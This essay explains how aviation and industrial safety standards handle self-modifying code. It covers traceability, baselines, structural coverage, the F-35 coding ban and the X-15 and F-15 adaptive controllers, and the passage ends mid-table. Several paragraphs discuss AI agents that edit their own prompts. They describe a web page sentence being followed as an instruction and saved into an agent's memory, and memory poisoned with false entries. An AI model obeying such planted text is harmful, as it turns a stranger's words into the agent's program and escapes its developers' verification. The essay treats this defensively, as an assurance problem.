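# What safety-critical software standards imply for AI systems that modify themselves

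## What safety standards assume about software, and the ways a system can change itself

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples are the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces, shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure is too high, or apply a car's brakes. A safety standard lists the work developers must do, and the evidence they must keep, before anyone relies on the software. Committees of engineers write the standards, and manufacturers apply them. In aviation, a public authority also examines the evidence before the aircraft enters service.

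DO-178C covers software aboard civil aircraft. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011, as the latest in a series that began in 1982. IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for electrical and programmable systems that perform a safety function, such as the reactor shutdown above. ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) called it the first comprehensive standard for car safety systems that combine electrical, electronic and software parts.

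The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C, which is not itself law, as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another way, but one who chooses this way must follow it in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also accepts DO-178C and allows alternatives that give an equivalent level of safety.

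### Safety levels

How much checking software needs depends on the harm it could do. Before the software work starts, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. They put the failure in one of five classes, which SAE's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* matches to five design assurance levels (DALs). Level A is for catastrophic failures, which could destroy the aircraft and kill many people, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. According to *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, developers must meet 0 objectives at level E, 26 at D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A.

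DO-178C's requirements increase most from level D to level C. Holloway and Graydon (2018), two NASA researchers, reconstructed for the FAA the argument that the standard leaves implicit, and their *Explicate '78* shows where the increase comes from. At level D, developers show that the software's requirements reflect what the aircraft needs and that the finished program meets them, largely without examining how the program works inside. At level C, they must also check the detailed design and the source code, and their tests must exercise every statement in the program. Level B adds few objectives, but somebody other than the author must carry out many of the existing checks, and the tests must cover the program's decisions as well as its statements. Level A adds no demands on the product itself, only requirements that concern confidence in the evidence.

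The other two standards use similar grades with different labels. IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, which depend on how bad the injury could be, how often the dangerous driving situation arises, and whether the driver could still control the car. The automotive letters run in the opposite direction from the aviation letters, so ASIL D is the most demanding grade, while DAL D is the least demanding grade that has any objectives.

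### The shared assumption

Safety assurance presumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before the system operates. Practitioners seldom state this assumption because it is so plainly true of ordinary software, but *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the FAA, does. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) goes further, saying that current civil aviation certification expects a complete specification in advance. Both studies concern aviation, but IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 prescribe the same order of work, from hazard to requirement to verified product.

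A system can count as predictable despite some randomness, as long as the variation makes no appreciable difference to what the system does. Every physical system contains some randomness, if only electrical noise in a sensor. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a program with several threads, parts that run at the same time and can interleave differently on each run. Engineers can still treat the program as predictable if its design handles the interleaving, for instance by ensuring that the whole computation always finishes before its deadline. The study set aside the terms "deterministic" and "nondeterministic" because they are complex, and focused on whether engineers can understand, predict and verify the effect of the adaptation.

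### One requirement, from design to baseline

A fuel gauge shows how the assumption works in practice. Suppose an aircraft maker requires the cockpit display to show the fuel on board to within one percent. The software team turns this into a requirement that the program calculate the quantity from the tank sensors' signals, to that accuracy, a set number of times a second. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so no simple formula gives the quantity. The conventional solution, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe, is to run a detailed model of the fuel system, store the results in a large table, and have the program look up the nearest entries and interpolate between them. That becomes the detailed design. A programmer writes the source code for it, a compiler translates the source into the executable program, and testers run the program on the computer that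 the aircraft will carry, with both normal and faulty inputs.

At each step the team records which requirement led to which piece of code and which test. This practice, called traceability, lets a reviewer start from the one-percent requirement and find the code and tests for it, or start from an odd-looking line of code and find out why it is there.

The team then fixes a baseline, the identified version to which all this evidence applies. Holloway and Graydon explain why each of the controls around a baseline is needed. If versions carried no unambiguous labels, nobody could be sure which program a test result belonged to. If the team did not control its tools, a different version of the compiler might produce slightly different code from the same source. Load control ensures that only authorised versions reach the aircraft and that the operator knows which version each aircraft carries.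 For software that mechanics load at the airport, the FAA circular adds protection against corrupted or partial loading, a part number that can be verified afterwards, and a safeguard against switching on the loading function by accident in flight.

Now suppose that the gauge reads high when the aircraft climbs steeply, and the team corrects the interpolation routine. The old test results are for the previous version of the program. The FAA circular requires the team to carry out a change impact analysis to determine how far the modification reaches and which checks to repeat. Holloway and Graydon point out that without change control, each fix would force the developers to repeat every stage in full. So the standards do allow change, and the work required depends on how far the change reaches. But they require people to analyze each change before it is first used, and a system that changes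 itself in flight skips that analysis.

Even for ordinary software, the chain shows only that the program meets its requirements. A separate safety process determines whether those requirements are safe. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents rarely explain why a given set of objectives is sufficient, so anyone who wants to know whether the standard's reasoning applies to a new kind of system must first work out much of that reasoning.

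### Adapting in development and adapting in operation

The companies Goodrich and Barron Associates tried replacing the fuel table with a neural network. This kind of network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds the results. In training, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the right one and works backwards through the layers, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The companies trained their network on data from the same detailed model that would have filled the table, checked it against separate data, and then froze the weights. The network needed far less computing capacity than the table.

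Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that once the network is fixed, it raises much the same safety concerns as any other fixed design. However, it can still behave strangely between tested points, so the developers needed a mathematical proof that its output stayed within bounds there. Developers also have to show that they have disabled the learning mechanism, so that the network cannot accidentally start adapting again.

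Even this frozen model breaks a link in the chain, because no weight in the network corresponds to the one-percent requirement or to any other. The FAA's August 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* accepts that nobody can trace thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic to higher-level requirements, and that existing software guidance is therefore inadequate for such networks. Developers can only show that the network as a whole behaves as specified. The baseline is still intact, because the network that flies is the one they tested.

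A network that kept learning in flight would also lose the baseline. The FAA roadmap calls AI that stays fixed "learned AI" and AI that continues to change "learning AI". Each new version of learned AI goes through safety assurance before use. This is impossible for learning AI because new versions appear during operation, so the assurance has to address the learning process itself. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history, which does not exist before release.

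A common compromise between the two is for the manufacturer to collect data from aircraft in service, retrain the network on the ground and send out an update. In the FAA's terms this is still learned AI, however often the network is retrained, but the manufacturer can only update as fast as it can assure each version.

### Four things a system can alter

The mildest form of self-change is to adjust a few parameters within set limits. A self-tuning flight controller compares the aircraft's response with the desired response from a reference model, and adjusts its own gains (the numbers that set how strongly it reacts) to reduce the difference. A controller that picks its gains from a table according to airspeed also changes its behaviour, but Wilkinson and colleagues do not count it as adaptive because engineers worked out every entry beforehand. For some self-tuned parameters, engineers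 can define a safe range and add a monitor that switches to a fixed value, such as the middle of the range, if the tuning goes outside it. They must then check that the sudden jump to the fixed value is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible to define either the range or the fallback value when the adaptive part sets the controller's gains directly.

Weights are also parameters, but a large language model has billions of them, and no engineer can give a safe range for each. Changing them can affect everything the model does.

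A system built on a language model can also change through its scaffolding, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that determines what runs when. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an AI agent at a given moment as a pair, *A* = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffolding around the model. The pair excludes the agent's working notes on the current task because the agent normally discards them when the task ends. Self-improvement in the survey's sense is a lasting change to θ or Σ. Changes to scaffolding are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to weights, and people can read them, since a prompt is ordinary text. They can still alter an agent's behaviour a great deal, and they can introduce their own faults, such as a memory that someone has poisoned with false entries.

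Finally, a program can change its own executable code. This is a form of reflection, in which a running program inspects and modifies its own structure. Wilkinson and colleagues mention middleware, the software layer between applications and the operating system, that reorganises its own work when demand rises. In an aircraft, such a change could make another task miss its deadline. They left this kind of system out of their detailed analysis because it looked extremely hard to model. This category overlaps with changes to scaffolding, since an agent's control logic is itself code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents rewrite their own programs, fits both categories.

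Self-modifying systems differ in what they alter, whether they stop changing before release, and who or what approves the changes. People may review every new version, or they may approve a range and method of change in advance and let the system change freely within those limits. An automatic test, called an acceptance gate, may decide whether to accept a change, or the system may adopt whatever it produces without approval.

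| System | What it alters | Does change stop before release? | Who approves a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning flight controller | Bounded parameters | No | Engineers approve the method, and a range where they can define one; nobody reviews each value |
| Frozen neural network, such as the fuel gauge | Weights, in development only | Yes | Developer and authority, for each version |
| Agent that edits its own prompts | Scaffolding | No | The agent itself or an acceptance gate, unless a person reviews each edit |
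| Model that retrains itself | Weights | Only if new weights wait for a release | The people who release each version, or else an acceptance gate or nobody |
| Program that rewrites its own code as it runs | Executable code | No | The program's own logic |

The retraining model's place in this grid depends on when its new weights go live. If its developer holds back each new set until people have checked it, the result is a series of frozen models, much like the manufacturer's yearly fuel-gauge updates. If the new weights go live at once, it is a learning system in the FAA's sense, even if the training algorithm is the same. The prompt-editing agent is also easy to misplace, because its developer can truthfully say that the model inside it is frozen, even though the agent that users deal with is different from the one the developer tested.

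## Why aircraft software rules forbid self-modifying code

The clearest ban on self-modifying code is in Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005), the programming rules for the F-35 fighter. Rule 2 reads: "There shall not be any self-modifying code." The stated reason is that such code is error-prone and hard to read, test and maintain.

The F-35 rules define three strengths of rule: a "should" rule is advice, a "will" rule is mandatory but needs no verification, and a "shall" rule is mandatory and requires verification. To break a "shall" rule, a developer needs approval from both the software engineering lead and the software product manager, and must document the deviation in the file that contains it. Nobody can waive this documentation requirement. Rule 2 has no built-in exceptions, unlike some other rules, such as the complexity limit, which certain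 long functions may exceed without approval.

Two managers could allow self-modifying code on the F-35, but their approval and the note in the file would cover only the routine that does the rewriting. A mechanic could not tell from either one how the program had changed by its fiftieth flight.

People have to do most of the checking for Rule 2. Perforce's *Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) C++ Coding Standards 2005*, a datasheet for the company's code-checking tool, lists it among the 29 of 233 rules that a tool cannot enforce by reading the source code. CodeSecure's *JSF AV C++ Rules Mapped to CodeSonar 8.0 Warning Classes* also marks it as unsupported. A likely reason is that C++ has no special statement for rewriting instructions. A program would do it by writing to a memory address, which it also does routinely for ordinary purposes.

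### Other safety documents

ISO/IEC 24772, an international catalogue of weaknesses in programming languages, covers dynamically linked code and self-modifying code in the same clause. A dynamically linked program loads some of its parts from separate files when it starts or while it runs, so somebody can replace a part without touching the program itself. In both cases, the code that runs may differ from the code that the testers ran. *Cross Reference of TR 24772-1 to sections DoD JSF C++ Coding Rules*, by the catalogue's committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, matches Rule 2 of the F-35 rules to this clause, but classes the neighbouring limits on length and complexity as matters of style, not vulnerabilities.

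For weapons, NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (AOP-52, 2016) requires that the design prevent unauthorized or inadvertent changes to the software, and "This includes preventing self-modification of the code." For safety-related code, the guidance also rules out overlays, in which different pieces of a program take turns using the same area of memory. Engineers may not patch safety-critical functions in the field and must issue the whole modified unit instead.

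NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* (2004) is more permissive, perhaps because engineers can't bring a spacecraft back for repair. It tells developers to prohibit patches during development but accepts that patching may be necessary in operation. It also expects some systems to be able to alter their own programming, and says these systems should check their stored program periodically, not only at power-up.

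NASA's guidebook gives different advice on reprogrammable logic chips, whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new file, depending on how the reprogramming is started. If it needs a physical cable, a software error in flight cannot set it off, and the main worry is that reprogramming invalidates most or all of the earlier testing. If the on-board processor can reprogram the chip, and the chip could contribute to a hazard, NASA wants engineers to treat the reprogramming command itself as hazardous and to guard against accidental use. Some chips can rearrange their circuits in the middle of an operation, typically in under 200 milliseconds. According to the guidebook, nobody had addressed well the question of how to assure the safety of such chips.

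### How DO-178C excludes it without naming it

DO-178C does not appear to mention self-modifying code. It calls for each project to write its own design and coding standards, and suggests restrictions on features such as recursion, in which a routine calls itself. The F-35 rules are one such coding standard, and they list DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, among their references. But a civil project whose coding standard did not mention self-modifying code would still have great trouble getting such code approved, because several of DO-178C's objectives assume that the program is fixed.

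Structural coverage is one of them. Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. The safety levels differ in the tests they would require for a routine that stops a fuel pump if the receiving tank is full or the pump is too hot:

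- At level C, one test with a full tank may be enough to execute every statement, since it reaches the instruction that stops the pump.
- At level B, the decision must also come out both ways, so the testers add a case in which the tank has room and the pump is cool. They still need not try a hot pump.
- At level A, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. They now need a third test, with room in the tank and a hot pump.

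A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

DO-178C also calls for developers to consider the longest time the code could take to run, because a flight-control command that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. To find an upper bound, an analyst works out the possible paths through the program and how long the processor needs for each. At level A, developers must also deal with any mismatch between the source code and the object code, the machine instructions that the compiler produces from it. If the compiler adds instructions that don't correspond to any line of source code, developers must verify them separately.

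### One overwritten instruction

Suppose the compiler turns the pump decision into two branch instructions. One jumps to the stop routine if the tank is full, and the other jumps there if the pump is hot. If neither jumps, the pump keeps running. The software passes its level A tests and goes into service.

The program also contains a diagnostic routine. If its checks indicate that the temperature sensor has failed, the routine overwrites the second branch with an instruction that does nothing, so that a bad sensor cannot cut off the fuel. During one flight, the routine overwrites the branch.

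| Evidence | What it showed at release | After the overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a hot pump and room in the tank | The pump stops | The file still records a pass, but the pump would keep running |
| MC/DC | Either condition can stop the pump on its own | Heat no longer affects the outcome |
| Traceability | The overheating requirement leads to a line of source and its branch instruction | The line is still there, but no instruction carries it out |
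| Match between source and object code | The instructions in memory come from the reviewed source | One instruction does not |
| Worst-case timing | An upper bound over every path | The bound may still hold, but nobody has shown it |
| Part number | Identifies the tested program | Identifies a program that is no longer in memory |

The timing entry is the least clear-cut. Deleting a branch removes a path and adds none, so the old bound might still hold. If the routine had written a jump to longer code, the bound would no longer be valid. Many processors also keep recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache. Unless the routine clears the cache, the processor may keep executing the old branch for a while after the new instruction has replaced it in main memory. Whether an overheating pump stops could then depend on what else the computer had been doing.

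Some of the evidence is unaffected, including the hazard analysis and the tests of the full-tank condition. The diagnostic routine may have diagnosed the sensor correctly, but the table would look the same, because the affected evidence describes a program that no longer exists.

The designers could have produced the same behaviour without having the program rewrite its own instructions, by adding a variable that records whether the sensor works. The program would then stop the pump if the tank is full, or if the pump is hot and the sensor works. Four tests satisfy MC/DC for that decision. The new behaviour would have a requirement, a line of source code and test results.

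### Five separate objections

Lockheed Martin's one-sentence rationale runs together several problems that have different remedies.

**Once a program modifies itself, the code that runs is no longer the code that passed the tests.** Any other change after testing, such as a replaced library file or an engineer's patch, creates the same problem, and the remedy is to test again before use. NATO requires complete regression testing of changed safety-critical functions, repeating earlier tests to see whether the change broke anything. A program that rewrites itself and continues running a microsecond later leaves no time for these tests.

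**Self-modifying code can create too many versions of a program to test.** If a routine can switch each of 20 branch instructions between two forms, the program has 2²⁰ possible versions, a little over a million, which is too many to test one by one. Ordinary software can have a similar problem. Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for two days in May 1999, planned for itself how to reach the goals it was given. NASA puts its possible execution paths in the millions, from which the testers chose 200 to 300 cases. In flight, the program failed to end an engine burn as planned because two of its parts were each waiting for the other. The same race between those parts had occurred thousands of times on the ground without leaving them stuck.

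The pump designers' alternative, twenty on-off variables, also has a million combinations. But its instructions stay fixed, so an analyst can often prove something about all million combinations at once.

**Self-modification undermines static analysis.** Static analysis examines a program without running it, for instance to show that no calculation can overflow. An analysis tool normally starts by mapping which instruction can follow which. If the program can rewrite its instructions, the map depends on values the program computes as it runs, but the tool needs the map to work out those values. An analyst can sometimes avoid this circularity by proving that the program can only ever write a few known instructions to a few known places. That might be possible for the pump routine, which has one address and two possible instructions, but not for a program that composes new instructions freely.

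**If a program can edit itself, a memory fault can look like a legitimate edit.** Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a programming error can write to the wrong address. NATO's guidance gives the example of a program that writes to the eleventh element of a ten-element array, and notes that the consequences of overwritten storage are especially hard to predict. It therefore calls for checking safety-related code when the program loads and periodically afterwards. The usual method is a checksum, a number computed from the program's contents. A changed checksum means a fault if the program should never change, but it could also result from an approved edit if the program may edit itself. The program could compute a new reference checksum after each edit, but then a faulty edit would get a valid checksum too.

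A fixed program also lets engineers use hardware protection. NATO prefers processors that keep instructions and data in separate memories, or else memory protection that separates them. It also recommends that the safety kernel, the small core that guards the critical functions, stay in memory that the computer cannot overwrite. Self-modifying code needs an exception to this protection, and the same exception could let a stray write change the program.

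**Investigators may be unable to reconstruct an incident.** This problem follows from the part-number entry in the table, though the rationale for Rule 2 does not mention accidents. After an ordinary failure, engineers can load the same version on a test bench and feed it the recorded inputs. Engineers eventually traced Remote Agent's stuck engine burn to a missing safeguard in one section of code. If the program had been rewriting itself, they would first have had to establish what that section contained at the time. A complete log of edits would solve this if the log survived the accident and the faulty program had recorded its edits correctly.

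### Borderline cases

In just-in-time compilation, an on-board compiler translates a program from an intermediate form into new machine instructions as the program runs, sometimes retranslating the most frequently run parts to make them faster. The program's meaning should stay the same, so the second objection is much weaker here. But nobody has tested the exact instructions the compiler produces, and the translation time is hard to predict. A developer can avoid both problems by compiling everything before release; otherwise, the safety argument must also cover the on-board compiler.

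With interpreted code, the machine instructions never change. A fixed program, the interpreter, reads a script line by line and carries out each command. Hardware that write-protects the interpreter does not prevent changes to the script, because it treats the script as data. Yet replacing "stop the pump" with "start the pump" in the script has the same effect as rewriting an instruction. A script that stays fixed after testing raises no special difficulty, and developers can include it in the baseline with the rest of the software.

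In DO-178C, a parameter data item is a file that influences a program's behaviour without altering its object code, such as a file that tells the same program which engine type an aircraft has. Developers may verify such a file separately from the program only if they have defined the file's structure and the values it may contain, and have shown that the program correctly handles every file that fits the definition. Otherwise, they must verify the program and the file together, and repeat that verification for each new file.

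User-modifiable software gives the operator more freedom. An airline might change the layout of an information page without asking the manufacturer or the authority to review it. The original approval limits what the airline can change, and the developer must protect the rest of the software from the modifiable part. The airline can make any change within those limits because the developer has already guarded against the most harmful one.

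### When data counts as code

Instructions and data are both stored in a computer's memory as numbers, and they differ in how the processor uses them. The sensor variable in the pump routine is clearly data, but it changes what the pump does, and the interpreter's script is data that does everything a program does. We therefore can't learn much about how something affects a system's behavior by asking whether it is code.

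DO-178C's treatment of parameter data suggests a more useful test, which is whether the developer can describe every permitted value in advance and show that the system behaves safely with all of them. The sensor variable passes easily because it has only two values. A fuel table can pass if the developer limits its entries and proves that the program handles any table within those limits. A free-form script fails because it can specify almost any behaviour. For safety purposes, data that fails the test is part of the software, and changing it is a software change.

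An AI agent's prompt is the text that specifies what its language model should do and how. When an agent edits its own prompt, the machine instructions and the model's weights do not change. Rule 2, read literally, allows this. Memory protection would not stop it, and structural coverage would hardly reveal the change, because a language model performs much the same arithmetic on any text. A handful of prompts can therefore exercise nearly every statement in the program that runs the model. The program could execute the same lines of code for "Never delete a file without asking" as for "delete old files when the disk is full", and the coverage reports would then be the same.

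A freely written prompt counts as code under the parameter-data test. Its permitted values are all texts within the length limit, and no developer can show that the agent behaves safely for each of them. The prompt therefore belongs in the baseline, with a version label and its own test results.

A user's question is also text that steers the model, but it need not count as code because it normally affects one task. Developers can test how a fixed agent responds to many kinds of question. An edited prompt changes how the agent handles every later question, including the kinds developers have already tested. In their survey, Ren and colleagues similarly count only lasting changes as self-improvement.

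In a language model, however, data can easily act as code. The model receives its instructions, the user's question and any web page it fetches as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the web page as if the developer had written it. If an agent built on the model then saves that sentence in a memory file that it reads at the start of each task, a stranger's text becomes part of the program, and the memory file is code by the same test.

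Developers can make prompt changes more like ordinary parameter data by restricting them. An agent that chooses among ten prompts, each tested beforehand, is in effect setting a variable with ten possible values. An agent that may only fill in a number within a stated range is also manageable, if the tests cover the range. Prompts are short, so a developer can easily keep every version for investigators. To replay an incident, investigators would still need the model version, the inputs and any random choices made while generating the output.

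If the agent's edits are unrestricted, each one needs its own change impact analysis. In the fuel pump example, an engineer could trace the altered branch and list what it affects. But a sentence added to a prompt can influence any answer the model gives, so engineers have no comparable way to show that an old test result still holds.

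## Adaptive controllers in flight: the X-15 and NASA's F-15

A flight controller compares the motion the pilot asks for with the motion the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The right gain, or strength of reaction, depends on speed and air density. A small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply at high speed and low altitude, but does almost nothing in very thin air. A gain that works in thin air can therefore make the aircraft overreact and oscillate at lower altitudes.

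According to lecture slides by Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, designers in the early 1950s wanted autopilots that worked across a wide range of altitudes and speeds, and found that fixed gains were not enough. One solution was to schedule the gains in a table, but engineers can fill in the table only if they already know how the aircraft behaves in each flight condition. The alternative was a controller that tuned its own gains, which in principle could also handle conditions missing from the table, such as a damaged wing.

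### A simple update law

Let *x* be an aircraft's roll rate in degrees per second, and suppose that it changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the effect of the control surfaces and *a* is a number that depends on the aircraft and the air. The engineers do not know *a*. They do know how the aircraft should respond when the pilot asks for a roll rate *r*, and they express this as a reference model with its own roll rate, *x*ₘ:

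d*x*ₘ/d*t* = *k*(*r* − *x*ₘ)

A larger *k* means a quicker response. If the engineers knew *a*, they could set *u* = *k*(*r* − *x*) − *ax*, and the aircraft would behave exactly like the model. A model-reference adaptive controller uses an estimate *â* in place of *a*, and corrects it using the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ:

d*â*/d*t* = *γex*

Here *γ* is the learning rate. If the aircraft rolls right faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive, so the estimate rises and the controller resists the roll more strongly.

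To check that this is safe, engineers look for a measure of the total error that can never grow, in this case *V* = *e*² + (*â* − *a*)²/*γ*. Substituting the equations above gives d*V*/d*t* = −2*ke*², which is never positive, so the system is stable in the sense that both errors stay within bounds. The update law does not guarantee that the estimate settles on the true value, which is a separate property called convergence. If the aircraft isn't rolling, *x* is zero and *â* doesn't change, even if it is wrong.

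The proof also shows why fast learning is attractive. If the aircraft starts out matching the model and the first estimate is off by 3, *e* can never exceed 3/√*γ*, which is 1 degree per second if *γ* is 9 and 0.1 degrees per second if *γ* is 900. However, engineers can't calculate this limit without knowing how wrong their first estimate is. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) makes the same point about learning controllers in general: the theory can show that errors are bounded, but cannot give the size of the bound without the detailed dynamics of the real system.

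The proof also leaves out sensor noise and delay. Suppose the aircraft is flying straight, but the sensor reports a small false roll rate *n*. The controller takes both *x* and *e* to be *n*, so the estimate changes at the rate *γn*². This rate is positive whatever the sign of *n*, so the estimate and the controller's gain both creep upwards. Engineers call this parameter drift. A delayed correction can push the aircraft the wrong way, and a high gain makes that push stronger. In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018), who led a control research group at NASA, notes that an adaptive controller tolerates less delay when its learning rate is large, and warns that incorrect learning is worse than no learning.

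### The X-15's controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber dropped it at about 45,000 feet. On its highest flight it climbed to 354,200 feet, where there is practically no air, before gliding back down. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes.

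The MH-96 had a reference model, and it set its gain by detecting oscillation, which starts in a control loop of this kind once the gain is high enough. The controller raised its gain until it detected a small oscillation, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. When the aircraft descended into thicker air, the control surfaces became more effective and the oscillation grew, so the controller reduced the gain. It did not estimate anything like *a*, and it needed no airspeed measurement or table.

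The system flew 65 times and did well in many ways. NASA found that it coped with changes to the aircraft, including an experimental coating that left one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. During re-entry, it damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system did. In most other phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about the same. They gained little from a perfectly constant response, since a pilot who gets too little roll can move the stick further.

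But the gain was often wrong. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could all look like the oscillation the controller was meant to detect, so it reduced the gain when it should not have. Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. Slack in the X-15's control linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the air had thickened. A large command could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation. The gain then rose further, until the control surfaces were swinging as fast as their actuators could move them. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so if pitch control used all the available movement, none was left for roll. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

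### The accident of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the last flight of the third X-15, flown by Major Michael Adams. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing. Nobody had required the experimenters to test the equipment for flight conditions, because it did not count as flight-critical. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes, and warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments.

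The aircraft drifted to the right as it climbed to about 261,000 feet. Adams switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the X-15 in thin air, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. Ground controllers kept telling him the flight looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

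The original accident board placed more of the blame on the pilot. According to a NASA history page, it concluded that Adams had let the aircraft go off course through distraction, misreading his display and possible vertigo. The display was easy to misread because its main attitude instrument had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues found that Adams's control movements late in the flight matched the mode that was not selected. But they found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They concluded that the electrical disturbance started the accident, and thought the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground control had called off the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

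The adaptive controller therefore did not start the accident, but it probably made it fatal. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to loads from the controller's oscillation, and think that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the aircraft's behaviour on that flight in a detailed simulation of the MH-96 (*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*). *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One accident is weak evidence about a whole technology, especially as so few crewed aircraft have used it. Still, research on adaptive control declined after the crash, according to slides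 that accompany *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues).

### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA returned to the idea with a heavily modified F-15 fighter, seeking a controller that could help a pilot land a damaged aircraft. The first generation of the Intelligent Flight Control System flew in 1999 and 2003, according to a timeline in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications* (2021). A network trained beforehand supplied the numbers that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls. SpaceNews reported that another algorithm estimated the same numbers from flight measurements, and that a second network, which learned online, stored the differences between the two sets. Engineers call this indirect adaptation because the system first estimates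 what has changed about the aircraft, then derives its gains from that estimate. The learned numbers have a physical meaning, so engineers can compare them with other measurements.

The second generation, Gen 2, flew in 2006 and skipped this step. Three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. Burken and colleagues give the update law for their weights *W*:

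d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*W*)

As in the roll example, the first term multiplies a learning rate *G* by an error *Z* and an input *B*, though the sign convention differs. The second term pulls the weights back towards zero to limit their growth. The designers also capped the weights and added dead zones, which made the networks ignore errors smaller than 120 percent of those seen in a healthy aircraft. The networks had only 23 weights in total, and the system updated them 80 times a second.

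The networks ran on a single research computer with no backup, so the engineers assumed that it could send a sudden, extreme and false command at any moment. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the protection against this. One monitor switched back to the conventional controller if the aircraft left a set range of speeds, angles and accelerations. In simulation, this was too slow. After a false pitch command, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g.

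The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter" that monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. Commands could change freely within a narrow window that slowly moved to follow them, so the network could make large corrections gradually. If a command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed there for more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller took over. With the limiter, the same simulated fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. However, the engineers set the limiter differently for different types and sizes of failure. They could do this because they had chosen the failure themselves, but the type and size of real damage would not be known in advance.

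### Where adaptation made handling worse

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* how two test pilots rated the aircraft. One simulated failure reversed the signals to the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings that kept this F-15 stable. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll, so pulling back on the stick made the aircraft roll as well as pitch.

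The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The table gives their ratings for holding a precise position beside another aircraft. It shows both figures where a pilot rated pitch and roll separately.

| Simulated failure | Pilot | No adaptation | Gen 2 adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard signal reversed | A | 3 | 2 |
| Canard signal reversed | B | 4 | 2 |
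| Stabilator frozen at its normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Stabilator frozen at its normal position | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Stabilator frozen 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| Stabilator frozen 2 degrees away | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Stabilator frozen 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
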